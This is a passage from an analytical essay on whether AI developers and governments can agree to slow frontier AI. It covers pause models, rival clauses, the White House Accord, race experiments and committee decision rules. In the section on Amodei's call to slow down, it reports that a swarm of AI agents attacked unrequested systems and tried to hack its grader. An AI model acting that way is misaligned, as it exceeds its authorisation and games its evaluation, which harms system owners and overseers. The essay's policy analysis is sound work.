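None of these remedies works if the parties can't tell who is cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of which starts six months behind. The pause can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it has lasted, the faster a country that secretly resumed research would reach the frozen frontier. The follower would need 12 months at the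 start of the pause, but less than six after two years. That leaves the other country less time to respond, which makes deterrence more expensive.

In Gan's illustrative numbers, the pause stops being sustainable after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes the pause unsustainable from the start. If both countries also carry out verified safety research during the pause, it can last 25.5 months. All of these are much shorter than the five-year pause in Gan's test case, a plan by the AI Futures Project. The inputs are assumptions, so the exact durations mean little, but the example shows that a pause may be sustainable at first and later stop being so.

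An agreement to hold back is harder for parties of similar strength. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement among several closely matched developers would face this problem with every member. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore suggests choosing the type of agreement that gives the first defector the smallest advantage in the race that follows.

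Gan's model has only two countries, and inspection becomes harder to organise as more countries take part. Two countries that inspect each other need two sets of inspections, while five that all inspect one another need twenty. A shared inspectorate could reduce that to five, but the countries would first have to agree on who runs it and trust it with their secrets.

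## Have developers and governments managed to hold back together?

By early December 2026, frontier developers had promised to audit their models, publish safety frameworks and keep some findings secret, but no group of developers or governments had agreed to limit how fast AI is developed. The groups that made promises ranged in size from two companies to 28 signatories, so their record is a rough check on the prediction that restraint gets harder as parties are added.

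### The early promises

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading lab stopped. That fits the theory, since each lab would have had to trust all the others. Anthropic's chief executive offers a different explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. Researchers would have learned little from the extra time. In Gan's terms, the value of a month was close to zero, and a lab would then refuse to wait however few rivals it had. Amodei ran one of the labs that carried on, so he is not neutral. But if he is right, the letter's failure is not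 evidence about whether having fewer labs makes it easier to hold back.

In July 2023 seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on managing AI risks. At the same time, the Biden administration said it would issue an executive order and seek bipartisan legislation, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). More than three years later, Congress was still debating bills on frontier models.

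At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework for handling severe risks, but each wrote its own, so the commitments did not set a common limit.

### Clauses about rivals

A company that writes its own safety framework can make its caution depend on what other companies do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections.

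There is a reasonable case for such a clause. If a rival has already published the weights of a model that helps with cyberattacks, another developer's safeguards against the same attacks protect fewer people. The clause may also deter rivals, because a company that drops its safeguards to win customers gains less if competitors can quickly do the same. But it won't deter a developer that has misjudged its own model and thinks its safeguards are adequate, and it has little effect on one that gives its weights away and has few customers to lose.

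When a rival clause fails to deter a careless release, it can lead to more of them. Suppose each of n developers has an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards for its own reasons. If every developer has a rival clause and always uses it, one such release leads all the others to follow. The chance of at least one careless release is 1 − 0.95ⁿ with or without the clauses, but the clauses raise the average number of careless releases from 0.05n to n(1 − 0.95ⁿ).

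| Number of developers | Chance of at least one careless release | Average number without clauses | Average number with clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 | 4.0 |

With two developers, the clauses double the number of careless releases, and with ten they multiply it by eight. This is a worst case, since a company may use its clause only partly or not at all. The extra releases also matter less if the first one causes most of the damage.

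Each developer would have to judge whether its rivals' safeguards are comparable to its own. The one quickest to think its rivals careless would relax its own safeguards first, and the others could then cite that as a reason to relax theirs. One developer's mistake could therefore weaken safeguards across the industry, even if no developer had been careless to begin with.

### The call to slow down

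On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down in making its models more capable. A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

Amodei gives two reasons for the change of mind. The first is that AI has begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the entire internet.

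*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours one Saturday in September. Supporters included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI. Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had already supported a joint slowdown in January. A drop in the number of competitors can't explain the wider agreement in September, because the number had not fallen since January. The new evidence of danger is a more likely cause, especially since similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

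More than 1,300 computer scientists then signed an open letter asking Washington to back international work on tools that would make a slower pace possible, according to the introduction of Fudenberg and Koh's paper on pacing. That is a more modest request than asking the labs to slow down at once. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. The worry is reasonable when the leaders ask for a common limit, because a limit on everyone's speed can also stop smaller competitors from catching up.

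A company gives up very little by endorsing a slower pace. But in Fudenberg and Koh's game, when danger is moderate, whether firms race or slow down can depend on what they expect each other to do. Public statements might therefore help even without penalties, provided each firm can see whether the others have really slowed down.

Amodei's plan has three steps, each involving more parties than the last. Anthropic could take the first alone, by giving outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, the same kind of access as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents, much as government supervisors work alongside staff at some banks. Next, frontier companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.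 By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, but the companies had not agreed on any speed limit.

Pacing, as Amodei defines it, does not mean halting training or technical progress. Two months after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, then the most capable public model. The company had never promised a particular speed, so nobody can say whether it broke its word by releasing the model.

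### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The Accord asks each company for four layers of controls, which Gan sets out:

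- internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The agreement is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) also reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. Because companies don't have to publish the audit results, one signatory may be unable to tell whether another is keeping its promise.

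The Accord's supporters disagreed about what should follow it. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The Accord's text leaves room for later laws. On the day of the signing, Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company also launched products designed to make its AI more persistent and independent.

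Of the five developers known to have matched Claude Fable 5 by early December, the two that had published their models' weights, Moonshot AI and Amazon, had not signed the Accord. It therefore leaves out the releases that are hardest to reverse. This gap matters more than the number of signatures when any one developer can cause the danger.

Competition law may also explain why the companies did not agree on a speed limit. Rivals who agree to develop their products more slowly could be breaking antitrust rules, and Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Gan points to Justice Department guidance under which officials judge qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Even the regular meetings on safety standards that the Accord calls for may raise antitrust concerns.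 A speed limit among American companies therefore probably needs the government's consent as well as their own, and on the morning of the signing Trump had promised not to "stifle" the technology.

### How far one company can lead

Amodei (2026) thinks a single company can improve other companies' behaviour without an agreement, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls a "race to the top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar influence, and the effect is strongest when the company setting the example is in the lead.

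The evidence for this is mostly Amodei's own experience, but embedded evaluators may be a case of others following Anthropic's example. Seventeen days after Anthropic committed to them, all six signatories of the Accord agreed to use outside auditors or evaluators. The timing alone can't show that Anthropic's commitment caused the agreement, since the summer's incidents had put pressure on everybody.

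The race to the top may not lead companies to slow down, even if it leads them to use evaluators. A company can attract staff and customers by copying a rival's safety practice, but it may lose customers by copying a slower pace. Gan's finding that other labs respond only partly to one lab's slowdown is therefore compatible with Amodei's account of how good practices spread.

By 30 November Amodei was asking for legislation. The proposed principles include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still thought a complete pause was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

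A more specific disagreement is over how many countries have to take part. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

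However much American companies slow down on their own, they can delay their progress only by the length of their lead before Chinese developers catch up. In early December, Moonshot AI's best model was 93 days behind the best public closed model. If Chinese developers kept advancing at their present speed while American ones went at half speed, the gap would close in 186 days, by which time the Americans would have delayed their own progress by 93 days. If the Americans stopped completely, the gap would close in 93 days, and the delay would be the same.

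In the September essay, Amodei hoped for "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities. A single year is almost four times as long as the gap between public American and Chinese models. The true lead could be longer, because American labs may have stronger models they haven't released. A slowdown in America might also slow Chinese developers who learn from American models, and the export controls Amodei wants to keep on China could lengthen the lead. But without a much longer lead, even Amodei's shorter slowdown seems to need China's participation.

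### Two companies keep a secret

The most concrete joint restraint so far involved just two companies. In early December *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

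Two companies can coordinate more easily than twenty, but this promise was also easy to make. Neither company's business depends on selling attacks on encryption, and keeping the findings secret did not require either to delay a model. A government agency was also dealing with both of them. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether the same two companies could agree to give up revenue or a lead.

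The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If another developer's model finds the same weaknesses, that developer's decision could end the secrecy kept by the first two. Meanwhile, restricted access gives people time to replace vulnerable systems, if those responsible for them learn enough to act.

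### Agreements between governments

Governments have found it easier to agree in broad terms than to make specific commitments. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, from the first international AI summit, had 28 signatories and focused on safety and fair access. By the New Delhi summit of February 2026, the emphasis had moved to "industry-led voluntary measures", according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that the American delegation went further and rejected global governance of AI in favour of national "sovereignty".

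Even so, larger meetings continued. The heads of frontier companies joined G7 leaders at Évian in France, and a few weeks later, in July, all 193 members of the United Nations met in Geneva for the first session of a dialogue on governing AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) places both meetings in a period when the two leading AI powers were moving further apart. Talks among 193 states can build support for common principles, but they can't replace an agreement between the United States and China.

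In September the White House took a narrower step, which Amodei welcomed, when it moved to set up a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. A hotline doesn't require either side to slow down, and each side decides what to report. It could still keep a government from mistaking an accident at a foreign lab for a deliberate attack.

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a wider agreement among nations that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 is a sensible place to try because it includes both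 the United States and China and is far smaller than the UN.

But Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain could pass such a bill on its own, but waiting for the compact would make it depend on other governments' agreement.

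### Whether smaller groups did better

The table compares the main attempts, starting with the fewest parties.

| Attempt | Parties | Promise or request | Limit on speed or release | How others can check | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators, 2026 | 1 company | Employee-like access for outsiders | None | Evaluators inside the company | Work has begun |
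| Statement on cryptography, 2026 | 2 companies | Restrict dangerous findings | Only on access to findings | Government knows of the findings | Access restricted, no pause |
| US–China hotline, 2026 | 2 states | Report incidents | None | Each side relies on the other's reports | Early steps taken |
| White House Accord, 2026 | 6 companies | Four layers of controls | None | Audits, which can stay private | Signed, no penalties |
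| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Publish safety frameworks | Each company sets its own | Published frameworks | Separate frameworks, no common limit |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 signatories | Broad aims on safety and access | None | No inspections | Further summits |
| Manchester Compact | G20 members, if they agree | Oversight, disclosure and independent checks | None announced | Not yet settled | Proposed |
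| Pause letter, 2023 | All AI labs | Stop some training for six months | Yes, on training | Left to the labs to arrange | No leading lab stopped |

One company's promise has the strongest outside check, and the broadest declaration has no inspections. We would expect this if every extra party made strict terms harder to agree on. But weak terms also attract more signatures, as in the "broad but shallow" treaties that Barrett describes, so an agreement's weakness can be a cause of its long list of members as well as a result. The comparison also mixes companies with states, and a company that lets evaluators into its offices takes a very different risk from a state that lets foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

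None of the agreements limits the speed of development, so they can't show whether a speed limit is more likely with two parties than with six. Only the 2023 letter and Amodei's September call asked developers to slow down together, and the September call may still succeed. Even if both fail, that would be weak evidence that a joint slowdown is unlikely, because two attempts with independent 50% chances of success would both fail a quarter of the time.

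A fairer test would compare the same promise across groups of different sizes. The closest example is outside evaluation, which Anthropic first adopted alone. It and five other companies then signed the Accord, which includes a version of the same promise. On its own, Anthropic promised ongoing, employee-like access, while the Accord calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator. The terms became looser as the group grew, as bargaining theory predicts. However, the Accord also had to suit a president who wanted the companies to police themselves, and he might have preferred the looser terms even if only two companies had signed.

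## What do experiments and other industries show about numbers?

AI developers have made too few agreements, and the terms differ too much, for researchers to isolate the effect of group size. In laboratory experiments, researchers can vary the number of players directly, and some industries have thousands of local markets with different numbers of competitors. Jury experiments and oil auctions show how well people allow for what others know. Other studies test whether competitors cut corners, whether one actor can impose its choice on everyone, and whether larger groups find restraint harder.

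### People and language models in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, participants chose either safe development, which moved their company one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Starting with the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

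A company that won or tied could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the company's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. If both companies always develop safely, each can expect to earn 59 units. If both always develop unsafely, each can expect 61 units when the maximum risk is 10%, but only 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%.

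The 338 participants in the main analysis took the risk anyway. On average, 64% of their choices were unsafe at the lowest risk level and 56% at both of the others. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at the 90% risk level than at 60%, and that their taste for gambling would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction.

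The clearest pattern, from an analysis not planned in advance, was that the odds of a participant choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence is weaker for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development if both companies had just chosen safe development, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The estimates suggest the opposite after a participant's own unsafe choice, with those who were behind less likely to choose unsafe development again.

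Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show whether a third would make people less careful. It does suggest that developers in a larger industry could have more occasions to cut corners, if they respond to any careless rival as the participants responded to their only one. If each rival independently had a 20% chance of cutting corners in a given round, a developer with one rival would see somebody cut corners in 20% of rounds, and a developer with four rivals would see it in 59%. Nobody has shown that people respond to one careless rival in the same way when their other rivals are still being careful.

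The game also leaves out the harm to others that makes an AI race a public concern. In the game, a setback hurts only the company that took the risk. The players couldn't talk to each other, had no regulator, and risked a few pounds in a session of about 20 minutes.

A companion study, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), had language models play the same game and extended it to groups of three, four and five. Two small OpenAI models played 180 of these larger races.

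| Number of players | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the group grew. Even a steady decline in safety would have been hard to interpret, because the payoffs also changed with group size. When everyone develops safely, each company earns 1 unit a round with two players, a third of a unit with three and nothing with four, and loses a fifth of a unit with five. The study had no matching two-player races for comparison, and it ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size.

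The wording of the instructions mattered far more than the number of players. Telling a model to act like a keen risk-taker instead of a very cautious one raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Changing the group size changed that share by at most about 11 points. Pham and colleagues also tested how well another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. These results may help someone who plans to let language models make competitive decisions, but they provide almost no evidence about how companies run by people would respond to another rival.

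Experiments with this game therefore have not tested the race models' prediction about the number of competitors. A better experiment would compare races between two, three and five players, with comparable payoffs, in which one player's accident could wipe out everyone's earnings.

### Holding back without an agreement

Economists have tested how the number of competitors affects restraint much more thoroughly, because competition authorities worry about companies that restrain themselves to keep prices high. In the standard experiment, each participant runs a company and repeatedly decides how much to produce. The price falls as total output rises, so the companies earn most as a group if they all produce less, but each can gain by producing more while the others hold back.

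Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments of this kind and ran new ones with two, three, four and five companies. The benchmark is the output that results if each company maximizes its own profit in each round, given what the others produce. Pairs sometimes held back, producing less than this. Groups of three produced about the benchmark amount. Groups of four or five never managed to hold back, and some of them competed so hard that they made almost no profit.

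These larger groups failed even though they had more to gain. In the simplest version of the market, with a straight demand line and constant production costs, restraint raises profits above the benchmark by 12.5% for two companies and by 56% for four. But a company that cheats while all the others hold back raises its own profit by a further 12.5% in a group of two and a further 56% in a group of four. Raising the rewards for cooperation may therefore achieve little if the rewards for cheating rise just as fast.

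Other experiments mostly had similar results. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews several, including one from 1963 that found slightly more restraint with two companies than with three. In another, restraint increased as the number of companies fell from six to four and from four to two. Waichman and colleagues found more restraint in pairs than in groups of three when participants couldn't communicate, but the difference was not statistically significant among the managers in their study. This exception makes it harder to apply the overall result to real companies.

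Larger groups don't seem to learn restraint with experience. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let companies interact for 1,200 periods to see whether restraint would develop. It did in pairs, but no group of four held back permanently, and average output in these groups stayed above the benchmark.

These experiments are good evidence that silent cooperation gets harder as parties are added. The change comes between two and four companies, which is close to the number of developers now at the AI frontier. However, AI developers can talk to each other and sign agreements, within the limits of competition law, while most of these experiments didn't allow communication. The experiments also involve gradual harm, where each company that holds back helps the others a little. They don't cover a danger that any one developer could cause alone. With that kind of danger, each developer would have its own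 reason to hold back if it trusted the others to hold back too.

### When the keenest actor decides for everyone

In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (2020), Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues tested a case in which one actor can impose a choice on the world. Solar geoengineering cools the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away. It is relatively cheap, so a single country might do it without asking anyone else.

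In the experiment, 144 students in Bologna worked in teams of two. Each team represented a country and had a target of 2, 6 or 10 units for the total amount of cooling, though the instructions never mentioned the climate. A team paid 4 tokens for each unit it produced and lost 10 tokens for each unit the total was above or below its target. A team with a target of 10 therefore gained by producing more until the total reached 10, whatever the other teams' targets were.

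In groups of six teams, two of each type, total cooling averaged 9.8, close to the 10 that theory predicts and above the 6 that would have been best for the group. The teams that wanted the most cooling produced 86% of it, and the group earned 82% of what it could have earned. Economists call this "free-driving", because the actor with the strongest preference drives the outcome for everyone.

The same teams had played in pairs first, where the total averaged 8.3. But every group of six included teams that wanted 10 units, while a third of the pairs did not. The difference between 8.3 and 9.8 therefore comes mostly from who was in the group, and doesn't show that people behave more selfishly in larger groups. The unilateralist's curse is similar, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with an extreme view. In this experiment, though, the researchers chose the extremes, and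 the teams disagreed about what they wanted, not about the facts, so sharing evidence would not have helped them.

In half of the sessions, teams could also cancel out each other's cooling in the last two parts of the experiment. In groups of six, this brought the average total down to 5.97, almost exactly the best level, but the total varied widely. It was zero or less in about 23% of rounds and 15 or more in about 16%. These groups earned only 34% of the possible maximum, whereas they would have earned 75% if nobody had done anything.

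When members had the power to push back, the total fell outside the range of their targets 26% of the time in pairs and 52% of the time in groups of six. Without that power, the difference between the two group sizes was small. Abatayo and colleagues suggest that some teams held back to avoid escalation, which made it harder for the others to predict the total.

Cancelling an action differs from vetoing it because a veto prevents the action, as when a regulator refuses a release. These teams instead responded to each other with more action. The closest parallel in AI would be states that sabotage each other's projects. The experiment is a reason to expect that the outcome would be less predictable if more states had this ability, even if each wanted only to restrain the others.

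Paying the keenest teams to hold back worked a little better. In *Governing Climate Geoengineering* (Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues, 2023), teams could offer to pay others for producing a certain amount. When teams could propose almost any deal, total production in groups of six fell only from 9.8 to 9.5, which could easily be chance. When they had to choose from a short menu of offers, it fell to 8.2.

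Under the short menu, payments took place 48% of the time in pairs and 28% in groups of six. In the larger groups, no single team could afford to compensate the two keenest teams, so at least two teams had to make suitable offers in the same round. The lower rate fits the prediction that bargaining gets harder as parties are added. Although deals were rarer in groups of six, the menu removed about 40% of the excess cooling there, as it did in pairs. The larger groups may have benefited from practice, because everyone had already played ten rounds in pairs.

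Ghidoni and colleagues found that having fewer possible offers explained most of the improvement, while grouping the teams into negotiating blocs added little. The finding about offers may be the more useful one for AI, because developers trying to agree on a slower pace might likewise do better with two or three standard packages than with open-ended talks.

### Inspectors who need customers

In New York State, private garages test whether vehicles meet emissions standards. A driver can choose any licensed garage and usually wants the car to pass even if it pollutes. The garage has a reason to pass it, because a satisfied customer may bring in repairs worth thousands of dollars a year. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) used more than 28 million tests at 11,423 garages to study whether competition makes inspectors more lenient.

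Garages with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles. Each extra competitor, up to the sixth, increased leniency by a smaller amount. Garages with more competitors were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Competition increased leniency most at new garages and less at garages whose customers were unlikely to leave.

Cleaner cars in busy areas could have produced the same pattern. To rule this out, Bennett and colleagues compared two kinds of test. Cars built before 1996 took a tailpipe test, which a mechanic can rig by temporarily adjusting the engine or testing another car instead. Newer cars took a computerized test that is harder to rig. Competition raised pass rates significantly more for the older cars, which points to cheating.

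The earlier calculation about developers choosing between two regulators kept each regulator's standards fixed, but these garages lowered theirs. If competition raised each regulator's error rate from 30% to 40% in that example, the chance that a harmful ability gets out would rise from 35% to 42%.

Small numbers can have the same effect. Bennett and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Becker and Milbourn, which found that bonds received higher safety ratings after a third rating agency entered the market. The companies that issue bonds pay the agencies to rate them. If the companies that signed the White House Accord can choose and pay their own evaluators, competition among evaluators could weaken the audits even if every developer keeps its promise. A public body could prevent this by assigning evaluators to companies.

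A study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* found that competition deters corporate wrongdoing in general. Companies under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. Companies that broke the rules did worse in their markets afterward, but the effect was significant only when they faced competition.

The two findings are compatible if the effect of competition depends on what customers want. Drivers benefit when their cars falsely pass an emissions test, while the public breathes the fumes. Many other kinds of misconduct drive customers away. Competition may therefore push AI developers to fix faults that annoy or endanger their own users. It gives them much less reason to prevent a model from helping a stranger build a weapon, and some customers will prefer a model with fewer safeguards.

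### Races to publish first

Scientists who determine the shapes of proteins compete to publish first. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which has objective measures of each structure's quality. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein used the archive to test whether competition makes research worse. In their model, working longer on a project improves it but risks losing the race. The most promising projects attract the most scientists, so the model predicts that these projects are the most rushed.

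As predicted, structures that looked more important beforehand attracted more competition, took less time and were of lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. Important proteins might be harder to study, but that wouldn't explain this difference. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive's founding in 1971.

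Scientists who race to publish first are competing for a modest reward. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that a team beaten to a discovery was only 2.6% less likely to publish its own work, though the winners got more attention. If scientists rush for a reward this modest, companies competing for an entire market may well rush too.

We can't tell from the study how much of the damage comes from the number of rivals. An important protein attracts more rivals and also makes winning more valuable, and either would be enough to make scientists hurry. Frontier AI has the same problem, because the prospect of enormous profits attracts new developers and gives existing ones more reason to race. An even more important difference is that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model's weights once they are published, whereas scientists can redo a poor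 protein structure a few years later, which is the assumption behind the estimated costs.

### Banks, where the evidence conflicts

Banks look like a promising comparison because their failures hurt outsiders and governments regulate them closely. Economists have studied for decades whether competition makes banks take more risk, but they still disagree.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that competition made American banks riskier by reducing the value of a banking licence. A bank in a crowded market expects smaller future profits, so it has less to lose by failing. Banks with more market power held more capital to absorb losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them safer. Jiang, Levine and Lin later reached a similar conclusion in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, using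 the removal of barriers between American states to identify which banks faced new competition.

However, Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, pointed out that banks with little competition charge higher interest on loans. Their borrowers need riskier projects to make a profit, so more of them default. By lowering interest rates, more competition could make banks safer. Jayaratne and Strahan found in 1998 that loan losses fell sharply after American states let banks open branches more freely, one of the reforms that Keeley had blamed for greater risk. But free branching also lets well-run banks expand, so the drop in losses may not be due to competition itself.

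Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) showed in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* that competition can either lower or raise that risk, because the lower interest rates it brings reduce defaults but also reduce the income that covers a bank's losses. In their model, the risk of failure generally falls as the first few banks enter a market and rises as more join.

Keeley's argument applies to AI more easily than the opposing one, which depends on how interest rates affect borrowers, something with no obvious equivalent in AI. A developer with a profitable business has something to lose from a disaster, and race models likewise predict that a company with many rivals has less at stake. But the banking dispute is a reason not to assume that more competitors must mean more danger. It remains unsettled after decades of data on thousands of banks, and there are only a few years of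 data on a handful of frontier AI companies.

### How far the findings apply to AI developers

A finding applies better to frontier AI if the study varied the number of actors within a similar range and the actors faced similar incentives. The grades below are judgements of how well each finding applies to a handful of developers who could cause a disaster for everyone.

| Evidence | Did the number of actors vary? | Model it tests | How well it carries over |
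|---|---|---|---|
| AI race between people | No, always two | Racing | Weak on numbers, moderate on copying a careless rival |
| AI race between language models | Three to five, but payoffs changed too | Racing | Very weak |
| Companies choosing output | Two to six | Coordinated restraint | Moderate for silent restraint, weak once developers can talk |
| Geoengineering | Two and six | Acting alone | Moderate on the keenest actor deciding, weak on numbers |
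| Payments to hold back | Two and six | Bargaining | Weak to moderate |
| Emissions testing | Yes, across local markets | Choosing an inspector | Strong for auditors that developers choose and pay, weak for the developers themselves |
| Protein structures | Yes, but so did the prize | Racing | Moderate on rushing, weak on numbers |
| Banks | Yes | Racing | Weak, because the evidence conflicts |

In the studies that vary the number of competitors most directly, the first few matter most. Companies that don't communicate largely stop showing restraint by the time a market has four of them, and garages stop becoming more lenient after the sixth competitor. The models of racing and of rational unilateralists show the same pattern. Going from two frontier developers to four would therefore probably change their behaviour more than going from ten to twelve. This applies only to how each developer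 behaves. Every new developer that could release a dangerous model still adds its own chance of a mistake.

None of the studies includes a disaster that ends the competition for everybody, which could bias their results in either direction. Developers who believe a disaster would destroy their business have a reason for caution that the students and garages lacked. But the students could learn from earlier rounds and the garages from earlier customers, while a developer may not learn that it was too careless until after a disaster.

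## Would fewer decision-makers be safer?

If every developer that can release a model alone adds risk, an obvious remedy is to have fewer of them. Governments could merge the developers into one project, keep new ones out, or leave the number alone and require joint approval for every release. The table compares ways for five actors to decide on a release, using the unilateralist's curse model with independent errors. A harmful release has a true value of V = −1, and a beneficial one V = +1.

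| Who decides | Harmful release goes ahead | Beneficial release goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five may act | 58% | almost 100% |
| Any two must agree | 18% | almost 100% |
| One actor alone | 16% | 84% |
| A majority must agree | 3% | 97% |
| Any four must agree | 0.3% | 82% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Going from five independent actors to one removes the curse and cuts the risk of a harmful release from 58% to 16%. But the remaining actor has only its own estimate to rely on, so it also withholds about one in six beneficial models. Requiring any two of the five to agree is nearly as safe as leaving the decision to one actor and blocks almost no beneficial releases.

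The gap between the two columns is a rough measure of how well a rule separates good models from harmful ones. It is 42 percentage points when any one developer may act alone, 68 with a single developer and 94 with a majority vote. Merging five developers into one therefore achieves about half of the improvement that a vote among them would. A merged project could hold a vote among its own reviewers, but they would be likely to make the same errors because they share an employer, a set of tests and a launch date.

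### How many approvals to require

In their 1988 paper, Sah and Stiglitz worked out how many approvals a committee should require, given its members' errors and the stakes. The best number is not always a majority. Let β be the total harm from releasing every harmful model, divided by the total benefit from releasing every good one. If one model in ten is harmful, and a harmful release does 90 times as much harm as a good release does good, β is 10.

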